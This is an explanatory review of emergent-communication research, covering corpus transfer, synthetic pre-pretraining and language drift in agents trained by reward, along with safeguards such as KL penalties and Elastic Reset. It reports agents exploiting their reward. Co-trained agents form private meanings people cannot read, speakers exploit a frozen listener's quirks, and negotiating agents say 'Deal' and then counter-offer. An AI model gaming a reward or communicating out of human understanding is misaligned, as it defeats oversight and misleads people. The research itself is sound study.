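Agents' messages can be used to train a separate model before it learns a human language. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022), Yao, Yu and colleagues had a speaker and a listener play a referential game with 2.8 million photographs from the web, using messages of up to 15 symbols. They then had the speaker produce a large body of messages and trained a new language model to predict the next symbol in them. Finally, they trained the same model on two million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia in each of ten languages, including Danish, Hebrew and Urdu.

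They measured the result by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about each next token in text it has not seen:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always chose evenly among 200 tokens would have a perplexity of 200. Training on two million tokens of agents' messages as well as the human text lowered perplexity by 24.6% on average, compared with training on the human text alone.

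The researchers compared the messages with two other kinds of practice text: Spanish Wikipedia and nested brackets, in which tokens open and close in the correct order and occur as often as Spanish words do. At two million tokens, the invented messages helped more than the Spanish. At five million the two were about level, and beyond that the Spanish helped more. Going from two million to 30 million tokens lowered perplexity by another 23.8% with Spanish as the practice text, but only 2.4% with the messages. Yao and colleagues suggest that the messages are simple and repetitive, which makes them easy to learn from at first but soon leaves little more to learn. In most cases the messages helped at least as much as the brackets, though not for Basque and Finnish when there was more practice text.

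To find out what the model was learning, the researchers altered the messages and repeated the test with 15 million tokens of practice text.

| Practice text | Perplexity, Romanian | Perplexity, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages from the trained speaker | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages, each with its symbols shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages about random numbers instead of photographs | 245 | 489 |
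| Messages from an untrained speaker | 313 | 575 |

Messages from an untrained speaker made results worse, so the benefit doesn't come from any extra text. But shuffling the symbols within each message left 81% of the gain for Romanian and 89% for Hebrew, so symbol order was a small part of what the model learned. For Hebrew, the difference was within the variation between runs. The result for random numbers was poor mostly because the agents never learned to communicate in two of three attempts. Messages from the third brought Hebrew down to 388, close to the result with photographs.

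Practice on meaningless brackets also helps, so meaning can hardly explain these gains. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which meaning could matter. A network learned to produce the agents' message for each photograph, and then learned to write English captions. With 5,000 photographs captioned by people, practice on the agents' messages raised the BLEU score from 14.1 to 15.3, while practice on English captions raised it to 18.5. With 50,000, the scores were 26.3 without practice, 27.2 with the agents' messages and 28.2 with English. With the full set of about 500,000 captions, neither kind of practice made much difference. The researchers transferred only the part of the network that processes the image, because transferring the whole network worked less well. The network may have learned from the agents which features of a photograph to pick out, but it learned the English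 words for those features from people's captions.

### Do the gains hold up?

In *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), Jumelet, Langedijk and colleagues tested Yao's messages in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. They trained DistilGPT2, a small model, on about 2.7 million messages and then on ten million words of human text. Its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, rose by 0.7 points to 70.8. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it rose by 1.4 points to 69.7. On MSGS, which tests whether a model generalises from grammar or from surface features, it fell by 0.1 to 80.0.

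These gains are too small to rely on. Jumelet and colleagues also report scores for a second baseline without the messages, which differed from the first only in its random starting point. It scored 1.2 points lower than the first baseline on BLiMP and 1.9 points higher on GLUE, so changing the starting point alone moved both scores by more than adding the messages did. The researchers acknowledge that they used too few random starts, and they left the messages out of their final model.

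The results may be weak partly because the codes came from games that weren't designed for this purpose. *XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) turned Yao's procedure into a standard test. A small model trains on 15 million tokens of an invented code and then on two million tokens of each of ten human languages. The code's score is the average cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Between the two stages, the program resets the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent individual symbols. This erases what the model learned about particular symbols, so any benefit has to come from the layers that combine them.

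In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) used this score to tune the game itself. They ran 1,171 trials in four successive searches, varying settings such as vocabulary size, message length and the number of wrong candidates. The best codes beat all the earlier invented codes in the comparison. The games that produced them allowed about 10,000 different symbols, of which the agents used about 1,000, whereas games in this field often allow fewer than 100. Longer training and more complicated objects also helped.

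The best codes also beat Hindi, but remained well behind Mandarin, French and Arabic. Hindi was an unusual case because the software used more than twice as many tokens for a Hindi text as for the same text in French, so a model with a fixed budget of tokens saw much less Hindi. The codes still lacked the long tail of rare words found in human languages, probably because every object in the game was equally common. Although people supplied no labels, the search still depended on human text, since it favoured games whose codes best prepared a model for Danish.

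### Cheaper practice text

If general structure is what transfers, programs can supply it as well as games can. A short program can write any amount of bracketed text, and no agents have to learn to communicate first. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reports that some bracket languages prepare a model for human text better than an equal amount of human text does and also improve its grammar, though too much of this training does harm. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports a similar advantage over web text for records of grids whose cells change by fixed rules. The project eventually plans to pretrain entirely on synthetic data and then use a limited amount of human text to teach meaning.

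Larger experiments have changed the explanation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to seven billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data. For a model with three billion parameters, a short first stage on brackets saved at least 21 billion of those tokens, while an equally short first stage on ordinary text made almost no difference. But the improvement didn't consistently come with better grammar. It appeared only with practice tasks that made the model better at retrieving something from far back in the text, such as a list of nouns.

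This may also explain why Yao's shuffled messages worked nearly as well as the originals, because looking back at earlier symbols still helps a model predict a shuffled message. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test text from games, so this is only a guess.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports less favourable results for synthetic data. The benefit shrank as the amount of human text grew, and when human text was scarce, repeating the same 100 million tokens several times beat every synthetic programme in the comparison. The two studies differ on how long the benefit lasts, but a warm-up on brackets is short, so it could still be worthwhile even if it is a poor substitute for repeating human text. An invented code has to beat both alternatives to justify training the agents, and so far it has had at most a modest advantage over brackets.

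### Putting a pretrained model into the game

The last approach reverses the order, starting with a model that has already learned human language and then training it further with a communication game. Steinert-Threlkeld, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Emergent Communication Fine-Tuning (EC-FT) for Pretrained Language Models*. Like Lazaridou and colleagues, they wanted models to learn language partly by using it. Their example was learning to translate without human-translated sentences, which Downey, Liu and colleagues (2022) developed into a full study in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*.

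Downey and colleagues started from mBART, a model pretrained on text in 25 languages. The usual method here is back-translation, in which a model translates a sentence into another language and then learns to recover the original from its own translation. Before this step, they added a referential game with 16 photographs. The speaker received a photograph in one version and its English caption in another. It then wrote a message in English or the other language in the pair, and the listener had to find the photograph. Because a Nepali message and an English message must both lead to the same picture, the game encourages the model to represent them in similar ways.

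The version with captions gave the best results. The table shows BLEU scores for each language, averaged over three runs and both directions of translation.

| Language paired with English | Best run, no game | Best run, game | Mean, no game | Mean, game | Game runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.90 | 15.58 | 14.69 | 10.37 | 1 of 3 |
| German | 22.39 | 22.42 | 22.32 | 22.14 | 0 of 3 |
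| Nepali | 3.60 | 4.14 | 3.44 | 1.42 | 2 of 3 |
| Sinhala | 2.95 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 1.95 | 1 of 3 |

Downey and colleagues emphasise the best runs, where the game helped in all four languages and improved Nepali by 15%. The Nepali gain was about half a point on a 100-point scale, and the translations were still very poor. In four of the 12 runs with the game, the score fell almost to zero, which never happened without it, so on average the game made translation worse in every language. Identifying failed runs to discard them requires sentences that people have translated, and the researchers used such sentences to choose among versions of each model. When the speaker received photographs instead of captions, all three Sinhala runs collapsed.

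The gains in the best runs may not be due to the game alone. Before the game, the model in those runs was trained on photographs with human English captions, which the model without the game never saw. No reported variant had this caption training without also playing the game. The Nepali and Sinhala words came from mBART's pretraining, and a KL penalty during the game discouraged the speaker from moving too far from ordinary text in those languages.

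## What happens to a model's English when it is rewarded for success with another agent?

A model trained on a human language can lose it when it is then trained to play a game with another agent. The reward depends only on how the partner responds, so two agents that are both still learning can increase their reward by using English words in ways no English speaker would. Researchers call this language drift. The best-known case is a Facebook negotiation experiment that newspapers reported in 2017 as machines inventing a secret language.

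### The negotiating agents of 2017

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, built agents that divide a small collection of books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. The collection is worth 10 points to each agent, but the agents value the items differently and neither knows the other's values. When one agent signals a deal, each separately states who gets what. If the statements match, each agent scores the value of the items it gets, and if they conflict, both score zero. Unlike players in a referential game, the agents have partly conflicting interests, but both still need to understand each other to score.

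The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise. The researchers then had them negotiate with each other and trained them on their scores with REINFORCE. When both agents learned at once, their English became ungrammatical and repetitive. One wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and went on repeating the last two words, and the other wrote "i can i i everything else". Mike Lewis told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that the agents were rewarded for reaching the goal, not for using good English. A Facebook spokesperson said such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal, according to Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017).

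Facebook's researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they stopped the runs that had drifted from English, changed the training and carried on. Their paper explained the change in June, as did Facebook's announcement of the work. By the end of July, however, the press was treating the episode as a narrow escape. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that an Australian television channel had called it an "artificial intelligence emergency".

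Some of the calmer accounts were also wrong in places. The Register blamed the strange English on a software bug, but the training had worked as designed and did not reward English. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) called the agents' shorthand the most efficient way for them to negotiate. The published excerpt hardly supports this, since the messages are long and repetitive and one agent never moves from its opening position. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that repetition could carry meaning, so that an agent might say "the" five times to ask for five of something. The paper doesn't test whether the agents had such a rule.

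Kahn was writing about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some posts appeared to call for private channels. He points out that those agents were already trained and did not learn from their conversations, so their English could not have drifted as the 2017 agents' English did.

For their published results, Lewis and colleagues trained one agent to negotiate against a frozen agent that imitated human bargainers. After every four updates from the game, they added one update on human dialogues. The learner's English stayed readable, and its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the frozen agent but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, and the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked on the frozen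 agent but made people walk away.

A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message had another habit. It would open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such phrases came near the end of the human dialogues and rarely met with more bargaining, so using them made the simulated partner more likely to accept. People found the tactic frustrating, even though the words were ordinary English.

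### What the agents gained and what the English lost

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chose a game in which an agent's message can be compared with a correct English sentence, which is not possible in a negotiation. The first agent translates a French picture caption into English, and the second translates that English into German. Both had learned to translate before the game. The first agent's reward is the log probability that the second gives to the correct German caption, so it does not measure the quality of the English in between. The researchers measured that quality by comparing the messages with human English captions of the same pictures.

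| Training in the game | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents | 12.38 | 24.51 |

About three quarters of the improvement in German came from training the second agent alone, which did not change the English. Training the first agent as well raised the German score by another 2.1 points and lowered the English score by 14.8. For a picture of an old man looking at a table, the first agent left out the word "man" and ended with "table table table", but the German still correctly mentioned a man. One model used "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 captions where people had written "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

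The choice of learning algorithm doesn't explain the loss of English. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) trained agents with Gumbel-Softmax in the same kind of translation game, and their German score rose by 11.32 points while their English score fell by 10.2.

### A game with two cartoon scenes

BLEU compares wording, so it can give a low score to a message that differs from the reference caption but is still clear to a reader. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested agents on people, collecting 400 judgments for each speaker. The models were small. The speaker generated text with a one-layer network that had learned English from captions of cartoon scenes, with a vocabulary of 2,685 words. Current language models have seen far more English, but Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift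 during RLVR Post-Training*, found drift in two of the three newer models they tested, both with about a billion parameters.

The scenes show two children, Mike and Jenny, with things such as tents, hats and bears. A round works as in the photograph game, except that the message can be a whole sentence and a wrong choice earns both agents −1 instead of 0. In the difficult rounds, the two scenes are similar. People given a random human caption of the target picked the right scene in 81% of these rounds, compared with 97% when another person chose the caption after looking at both scenes. A true description is therefore often enough, but a speaker does better by mentioning what sets the target apart, and the researchers hoped the game would teach this.

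They compared several kinds of speaker. One started without a language and invented a code from 100 symbols. Another learned only to caption the target, without playing the game or taking the other scene into account. Some started from this captioning model and updated its weights using the game's reward, with or without a KL penalty. Others learned from captions and the game at the same time.

The last group, called rerankers, left the captioning model frozen. It produced 20 candidate sentences for the target, and the reward trained only a separate component that chose among them. The most successful was the noisy-channel reranker, which chose a sentence $s$ with probability

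$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\;\propto\;p(t\mid s,u)\;p(s\mid u_t)$$

Here $u$ is the pair of scenes, $t$ says which one is the target, and $u_t$ is the target scene. The factor $p(s\mid u_t)$ is the captioning model's probability for the sentence, rescaled so that the probabilities of the 20 candidates add up to one. The factor $p(t\mid s,u)$ is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the sentence, and this is the factor the game trains. Suppose "Mike is wearing a hat" has a captioning probability of 0.5 but fits both scenes equally well, so the listener estimate is 0.5. "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" has a captioning probability of only 0.3, but its listener estimate is 0.9. The more informative sentence scores slightly higher, with a product of 0.27 against 0.25. A simpler reranker, the product of experts, learned to score sentences directly, without estimating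 what a listener would do.

Each speaker trained with a listener that learned alongside it. The researchers then tested the speaker with that listener, with people, and, except for the invented code, with a frozen listener. The frozen listener had already been trained on human captions that a program picked for sharing few words with captions of the other scene. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the difficult set, where guessing would give 50%.

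| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Frozen listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98% | not tested | 50% |
| Captioning only | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Reward fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Captions and game together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 84% | 86% |

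The captioning row is for a model that always chose the most likely next word. People could only guess what the speaker with the best score among partners meant. Wherever the reward could change the captioning model itself, people understood its output less well than plain captions, even with a KL penalty. The noisy-channel reranker, by contrast, did eight points better with people than captioning alone. With 400 judgments, a score near 80% is uncertain by about four points either way, so the other reranker's three-point lead could be chance.

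The noisy-channel speaker and the captioning speaker had learned from the same human captions and differed mainly in the game. Comparing them therefore supports the weak claim that play can add something to human language data. Play improved the choice among sentences, but people's captions supplied all the English. The method depends on the frozen model offering a suitable sentence among its 20 candidates. Lazaridou and colleagues expected it to work poorly with more general models such as GPT-2, whose samples might have little to do with the situation.

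### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

The researchers distinguished three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. After fine-tuning without a KL penalty, one message began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measured structural drift by calculating the log probability of each message under a language model that had no access to the pictures. Values closer to zero mean more ordinary English. The average was −8.6 for plain captioning, −11.8 for fine-tuning with the penalty and −442 for fine-tuning without it.

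In semantic drift, words stop matching what they literally describe, as when Lee's agents called a child a punk. The product-of-experts reranker sometimes used "tree" for the ground and produced "the tent is in the tree", which was grammatical but false of the picture. Lazaridou and colleagues measured semantic drift by again taking the log probability of the message, this time under a model given the target picture. They also counted how many words the message shared with human captions of the target.

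These measures don't separate the two kinds of drift cleanly. A string of "camping" is improbable whether or not a model is given the picture, so the speaker fine-tuned without a penalty also had by far the worst semantic score, −280. The reranker that misused "tree" scored −8.8, not far below plain captioning at −7.7, so an occasional wrong word barely affects the average. The 2020 translation study tested meaning more directly by having an image-ranking program try to pick the right picture out of 20 using only the English message.

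Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the trained partner and how a person interprets the same message. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated it by subtracting people's success from the partner's:

$$\Delta = \text{success with the co-trained listener}-\text{success with people}$$

For the invented code, this gives 98% − 50%, or 48 points, but its messages weren't English. The two measures of structural and semantic drift also don't depend on the other scene, so they cannot detect a message that is in good English and describes the target accurately but doesn't help tell the scenes apart.

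The baseline for $\Delta$ should also be below zero, because people are better at reading English captions than this small listener. When a program sent randomly chosen human captions, which left no room for a private code, the listener trained on them picked correctly 74% of the time and people 81%, so $\Delta$ was −7 points. A speaker with a $\Delta$ of zero may therefore already share some private meanings with its partner.

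### "Mike has a hat"

To test whether pragmatic drift can occur alone, the researchers prevented the other two kinds of drift. They had the product-of-experts reranker choose from up to five captions that people had written for the target, so every message was fluent English that described the target. They then varied how much of the two agents the game could change.

| What the game trained, besides the listener's language network | Co-trained listener | People | Gap |
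|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker only | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Reranker and the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 points |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 points |

When the game could change more of the agents, they understood each other better, but people understood them less well. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so people could only guess, but the speaker's partner picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as that Mike had a yellow hat, or even that the target picture was darker.

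Agents can convey a private meaning with a true sentence, because the choice of sentence carries information. Suppose five captions are true of a scene, and the speaker picks the one about the hat whenever the target is the darker of two pictures. A partner that has learned this habit can ignore hats and choose the darker picture. Five captions are more than enough to signal which of two pictures is the target. Training the image networks probably makes such habits easier to form, because the agents can learn to detect details that people would not notice or mention.

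The gap widened mostly because the partner's success rose by eight points. People's success fell by four, which is close to what chance could produce if each figure rests on 400 judgments. People succeeded 81% of the time with random human captions, and they did better than that even with the speaker that had the largest gap. So the game had taught that speaker to choose captions that help people as well as captions that work only for its partner.

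The partner's score rises in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish these two lessons. The experiment shows that, in this setting, success with a co-trained partner is not a valid measure of human understanding. Adding checks for grammar and literal truth wouldn't solve the problem, because the captions in this test had perfect grammar and described the target correctly.

### Training with a frozen listener

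A frozen listener cannot adapt to the speaker's habits, because it doesn't learn. The one in the main experiment also seemed a good stand-in for people, since its score was within eight points of theirs for every speaker compared. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore retrained four of the speakers with this listener providing the reward.

| Speaker | People, after training with a co-trained listener | People, after training with the frozen listener | Frozen listener, after the same training |
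|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Captions and game together | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 87% | 88% |

People understood three of the four speakers better than before, though the noisy-channel reranker gained only one point. They understood the fourth, which learned from captions and the game together, slightly less well. The reward could change the captioning weights of two speakers, and neither reached the 78% of plain captioning.

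The frozen listener also predicted people's scores less accurately once speakers trained against it. For the speaker that learned from captions and the game together, the listener and people had both scored 71%. After retraining, the listener scored 80% and people scored 68%. For the product-of-experts reranker, both had scored 81%, but after retraining the listener scored seven points higher than people. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that a fixed listener largely prevents semantic drift but that a speaker can still exploit statistical quirks in how the listener behaves. The frozen listener can't learn a new meaning for "Mike has a hat", but if it already tends to pick darker pictures when it reads about hats, the speaker can learn to mention hats to get a darker picture picked. Ouyang's reward model could be over-optimized in the same way.

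## What keeps the agents' language close to human use?

A speaker can still exploit the quirks of a frozen listener, so researchers have also constrained the speaker. They add penalties to its reward, or interrupt training to move it back towards an earlier version. Many of the tests use the game in which two agents translate French into German through English, because a fall in the English BLEU score measures drift directly.

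### A penalty for leaving the original model

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard in RLHF, and a short derivation shows which messages it leads to. For a given picture, let $\pi_0(m)$ be the original speaker's probability for message $m$, $\pi(m)$ the trained speaker's, and $r(m)$ the average reward the message earns. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,r(m)-\beta\sum_m\pi(m)\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}$$

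Now define a new distribution, in which $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(m)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(m)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(m)}{\pi_0(m)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_m\pi(m)\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi^*(m)}$$

The last sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the speaker does best when $\pi = \pi^*$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\pi^*$ as the original model tilted towards high-reward responses. Training only approximates $\pi^*$, because nobody can compute a sum over all possible messages.

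With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.25$, no message can become more than $e^4\approx55$ times as likely as it was before training. A string of repeated words that starts with a probability of one in a billion therefore stays rare, which is why the penalty works well against structural drift. The penalty also discourages false descriptions if the original speaker had access to the picture and gave them a low probability.

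Pragmatic drift can occur without any KL penalty. Suppose the target is a brown dog and the other picture shows a black one. The original speaker says "a dog" with probability 0.6 and "a brown dog" with probability 0.4. People who hear "a dog" have to guess, so they succeed with probability $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times1=0.7$. But if the speaker always says "a black dog" when the black one is the target, a co-trained listener can learn that "a dog" means the brown one. Both messages then get a reward of 1, so the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for both and the speaker's optimal policy $\pi^*$ equals its original policy $\pi_0$. Because only the listener has changed, the KL penalty is zero whatever the value of $\beta$. The agents score 1.0, while people still score 0.7.

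A frozen listener that reads the words as people do gives "a dog" an average reward of 0.5 and "a brown dog" a reward of 1. With $\beta=0.25$,

$$\pi^*(\text{a brown dog})=\frac{0.4\,e^{4}}{0.6\,e^{2}+0.4\,e^{4}}\approx0.83$$

and people's success rises to $0.17\times0.5+0.83\approx0.92$. With $\beta=1$ the probability of "a brown dog" would rise only to 0.52. A weaker penalty is better here, but only because this listener has no quirks for the speaker to exploit.

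In the game with cartoon scenes, the penalty helped people and slightly reduced the agents' own success, but people still did worse than with plain captions. Sullivan and Koller prove that when the reward depends only on a correct final answer, any limit on drift lowers the achievable reward, and a looser limit allows a higher one. However, their definition of drift is very broad. A model that always gave the right answer in plain English would have infinite drift if people sometimes give other answers, because it would give those answers no probability. They accept that only the answers may change, but count that as drift too. The theorem doesn't show how much a practical limit would lower the reward, and the paper's experiments don't test it.

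### Scoring the English

Lee and colleagues tried adding two scores to the first agent's reward in the translation game. The first is the log probability of its English message under a separate language model. The second comes from a program trained to match photographs with captions, and is higher when the message fits the photograph that the French sentence describes. The full reward is

$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid m)+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m)+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{photograph}\mid m)$$

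where $m$ is the English message and $p_B$ is the second agent's probability for the correct German caption. The table gives average BLEU scores over three runs. Before the game, the English score was 27.18 and the German score 16.30.

| Added to the reward | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Photograph score | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Language-model score (Wikipedia text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
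| Both (Wikipedia text) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Language-model score (picture captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both (picture captions) | 26.24 | 27.86 |

The safeguards did not hurt performance in this game. The agents' German improved along with their English, perhaps because they had fewer possible codes to search through. Sullivan and Koller's theorem concerns the highest reward a model could reach, and these agents were well short of it, since a model trained to translate French directly into German scored 30.73.

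The language-model score did the most to keep the agents' language close to human use, but it had side effects. The first agent overused common words and put quotation marks throughout its captions, because these were frequent in the language model's training text. With the language-model score alone, the agents still sometimes gave words new meanings, though less often than with no added score. Lee and colleagues found no such cases once they added the photograph score.

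The caption-matching program is in effect a frozen listener, since it rewards messages that point to the right picture. This limits semantic drift, and might also limit pragmatic drift if the wrong pictures were similar enough to the right one, but the experiment didn't test that. The program had learned from human captions in Flickr30k, the same collection the game's photographs come from. Human captions therefore helped determine the agents' reward, even though the agents never received the English captions during the game.

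Automatic language scores can also be wrong. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a reasoning model that answered a Thai maths question in a jumbled mix of languages that included English and Chinese. A language detector rated the answer as almost certainly pure Thai.

### Human examples during the game

Another safeguard keeps training the speaker on human examples while it plays. Lowe and colleagues' supervised self-play can do this by alternating the two kinds of training, or a developer can add their losses together:

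$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{game}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$$

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* relates this method to the KL penalty. KL divergence changes when the two distributions swap places. If $q$ is the distribution of human text and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}[\log q(m)],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=-H(q)-\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q}[\log\pi(m)]$$

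To lower the first quantity, an agent must write messages that are probable as human text, which Lee's language-model score also rewards, and keep them varied. To lower the second, it must give high probability to what people wrote, which is what ordinary training on human examples teaches. In this study's translation game, penalizing the first quantity gave worse results in both languages than using no safeguard. Without the entropy term, which rewards variety, the penalty did better than no safeguard, but the English still drifted.

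Human examples worked much better, though the results depended on the weight $\alpha$. The scores are averages over five runs, each taken at the point where the German was best. The last column shows how often an image-ranking program used the English message to pick the right picture out of 20.

| Method | German | English | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
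| No safeguard | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Human examples, $\alpha=0.1$ | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Human examples, $\alpha=1$ | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Human examples, $\alpha=5$ | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Without a safeguard, the English score fell by 14.9 points on this measure, more than the 10.2 points reported elsewhere in the paper. Human examples with a weight of $\alpha=1$ prevented this drop without reducing the German score, but a higher weight kept the German score lower.

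### A teacher and a student

The last row of the table is the method that the paper introduces. Seeded iterated learning uses no human examples once the game has started. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The program copies the current speaker and listener, called the students, to make two teachers. In the first cycle the students are the pretrained agents.
2. The teachers play the game and learn from its reward, for 4,000 steps in the translation game. Their English may begin to drift.
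3. The teacher speaker writes its most likely message for each of a set of training inputs.
4. The student speaker learns to imitate these messages, but only for 200 steps.
5. The student listener learns to understand the student speaker, whose weights stay fixed, for 300 steps.
6. The students become the starting point for the next pair of teachers.

The idea comes from research on how languages evolve. When each generation learns from a limited number of examples, regular patterns are easier to pass on than exceptions. The short imitation phase has a similar effect, because the student tends to pick up what is consistent in the teacher's messages and miss its newer oddities. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. The researchers also tried starting each new student from the original pretrained model, but the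 task score soon stopped improving.

The researchers first tested seeded iterated learning in a small signalling game called the Lewis game. Its 3,125 objects each have five properties with five possible values, and the target language has one word for each value. The agents learned from ten labelled objects, played with 30 others and were tested on the rest. At the start they got about 65% of both the words and the properties right. Ordinary play and play mixed with labelled examples improved both scores, but the agents ended up communicating more properties than they named correctly, so they sometimes succeeded with the wrong word. Seeded iterated learning scored highest on both measures. The researchers had chosen ten labelled objects because, with more, the agents solved the game in the target language and there was no drift to study.

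In the translation game, the method scored about a point higher in German than human examples with $\alpha=1$, but slightly lower in English. When the researchers stopped the cycles partway through and continued with ordinary play, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving. The reward was still moving the agents away from English, and the method limited this only while it ran.

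In a small test, 22 people also compared the translations. When shown the French source, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from the agent with no safeguard 88% of the time. They preferred them to the pretrained agent's translations 60% of the time and to those from training with human examples 63% of the time, but both differences could be due to chance. They preferred human translations to those from seeded iterated learning 77% of the time. The participants were judging translations, so the test doesn't show whether they would have understood a message in a game.

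In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) ran the translation game for longer and found a weakness in each method. When human examples were the only safeguard, the English collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Around the same time, the updates from the game and from the human examples began to pull the speaker's weights in opposite directions. A larger $\alpha$ delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. With seeded iterated learning, the English didn't collapse, but the speaker gave lower probability to the translations people had written.

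The supervised variant trains the teacher on human examples while it plays, and the student still only imitates the teacher. It kept the German score about as high, avoided the collapse and ended with the best English. It also fitted human translations better than the original method, though not as well as training with human examples alone. Mixing human examples into the student's training instead was unstable. Lu and colleagues reported results for the variant only in the translation game.

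A later attempt to repeat the success of the original method failed, even though two of its inventors took part.

### Resetting the speaker

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues made that attempt in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023). They treat drift in games and over-optimization in RLHF as the same problem, in which a model scores higher on an imperfect reward but loses something it could do before. They expect the problem to be worse when the source of the reward also changes during training, as a co-trained listener does.

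Their method, Elastic Reset, keeps a running average $\bar\theta$ of the speaker's weights $\theta$. After every training step,

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\eta\,\bar\theta+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

where $\eta$ is slightly below 1. At long intervals the program replaces the speaker's weights with the average and restarts the average from the original weights $\theta_0$. In a test on film reviews, resetting to the average alone preserved more of the reward, and resetting straight to the original model limited drift better at high rewards. The combination beat both.

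For the translation game they used newer networks, trained them with REINFORCE and reset them twice in 50,000 steps.

| Method | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| First agent frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| No safeguard | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Human examples | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept the English as good as a frozen agent's and lost only 0.3 points in German. The KL penalty hardly helped, possibly because it compared the messages with a general language model that had no access to the French. Such a penalty can encourage fluent English, but it doesn't measure whether the English correctly translates the French.

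Seeded iterated learning performed worse than using no safeguard in both languages, despite extensive tuning and correspondence with its authors. The original experiments used a different kind of network and trained the speaker with Gumbel-Softmax, which may explain the difference. But a method that depends so much on these choices is a risky way to protect a model's English.

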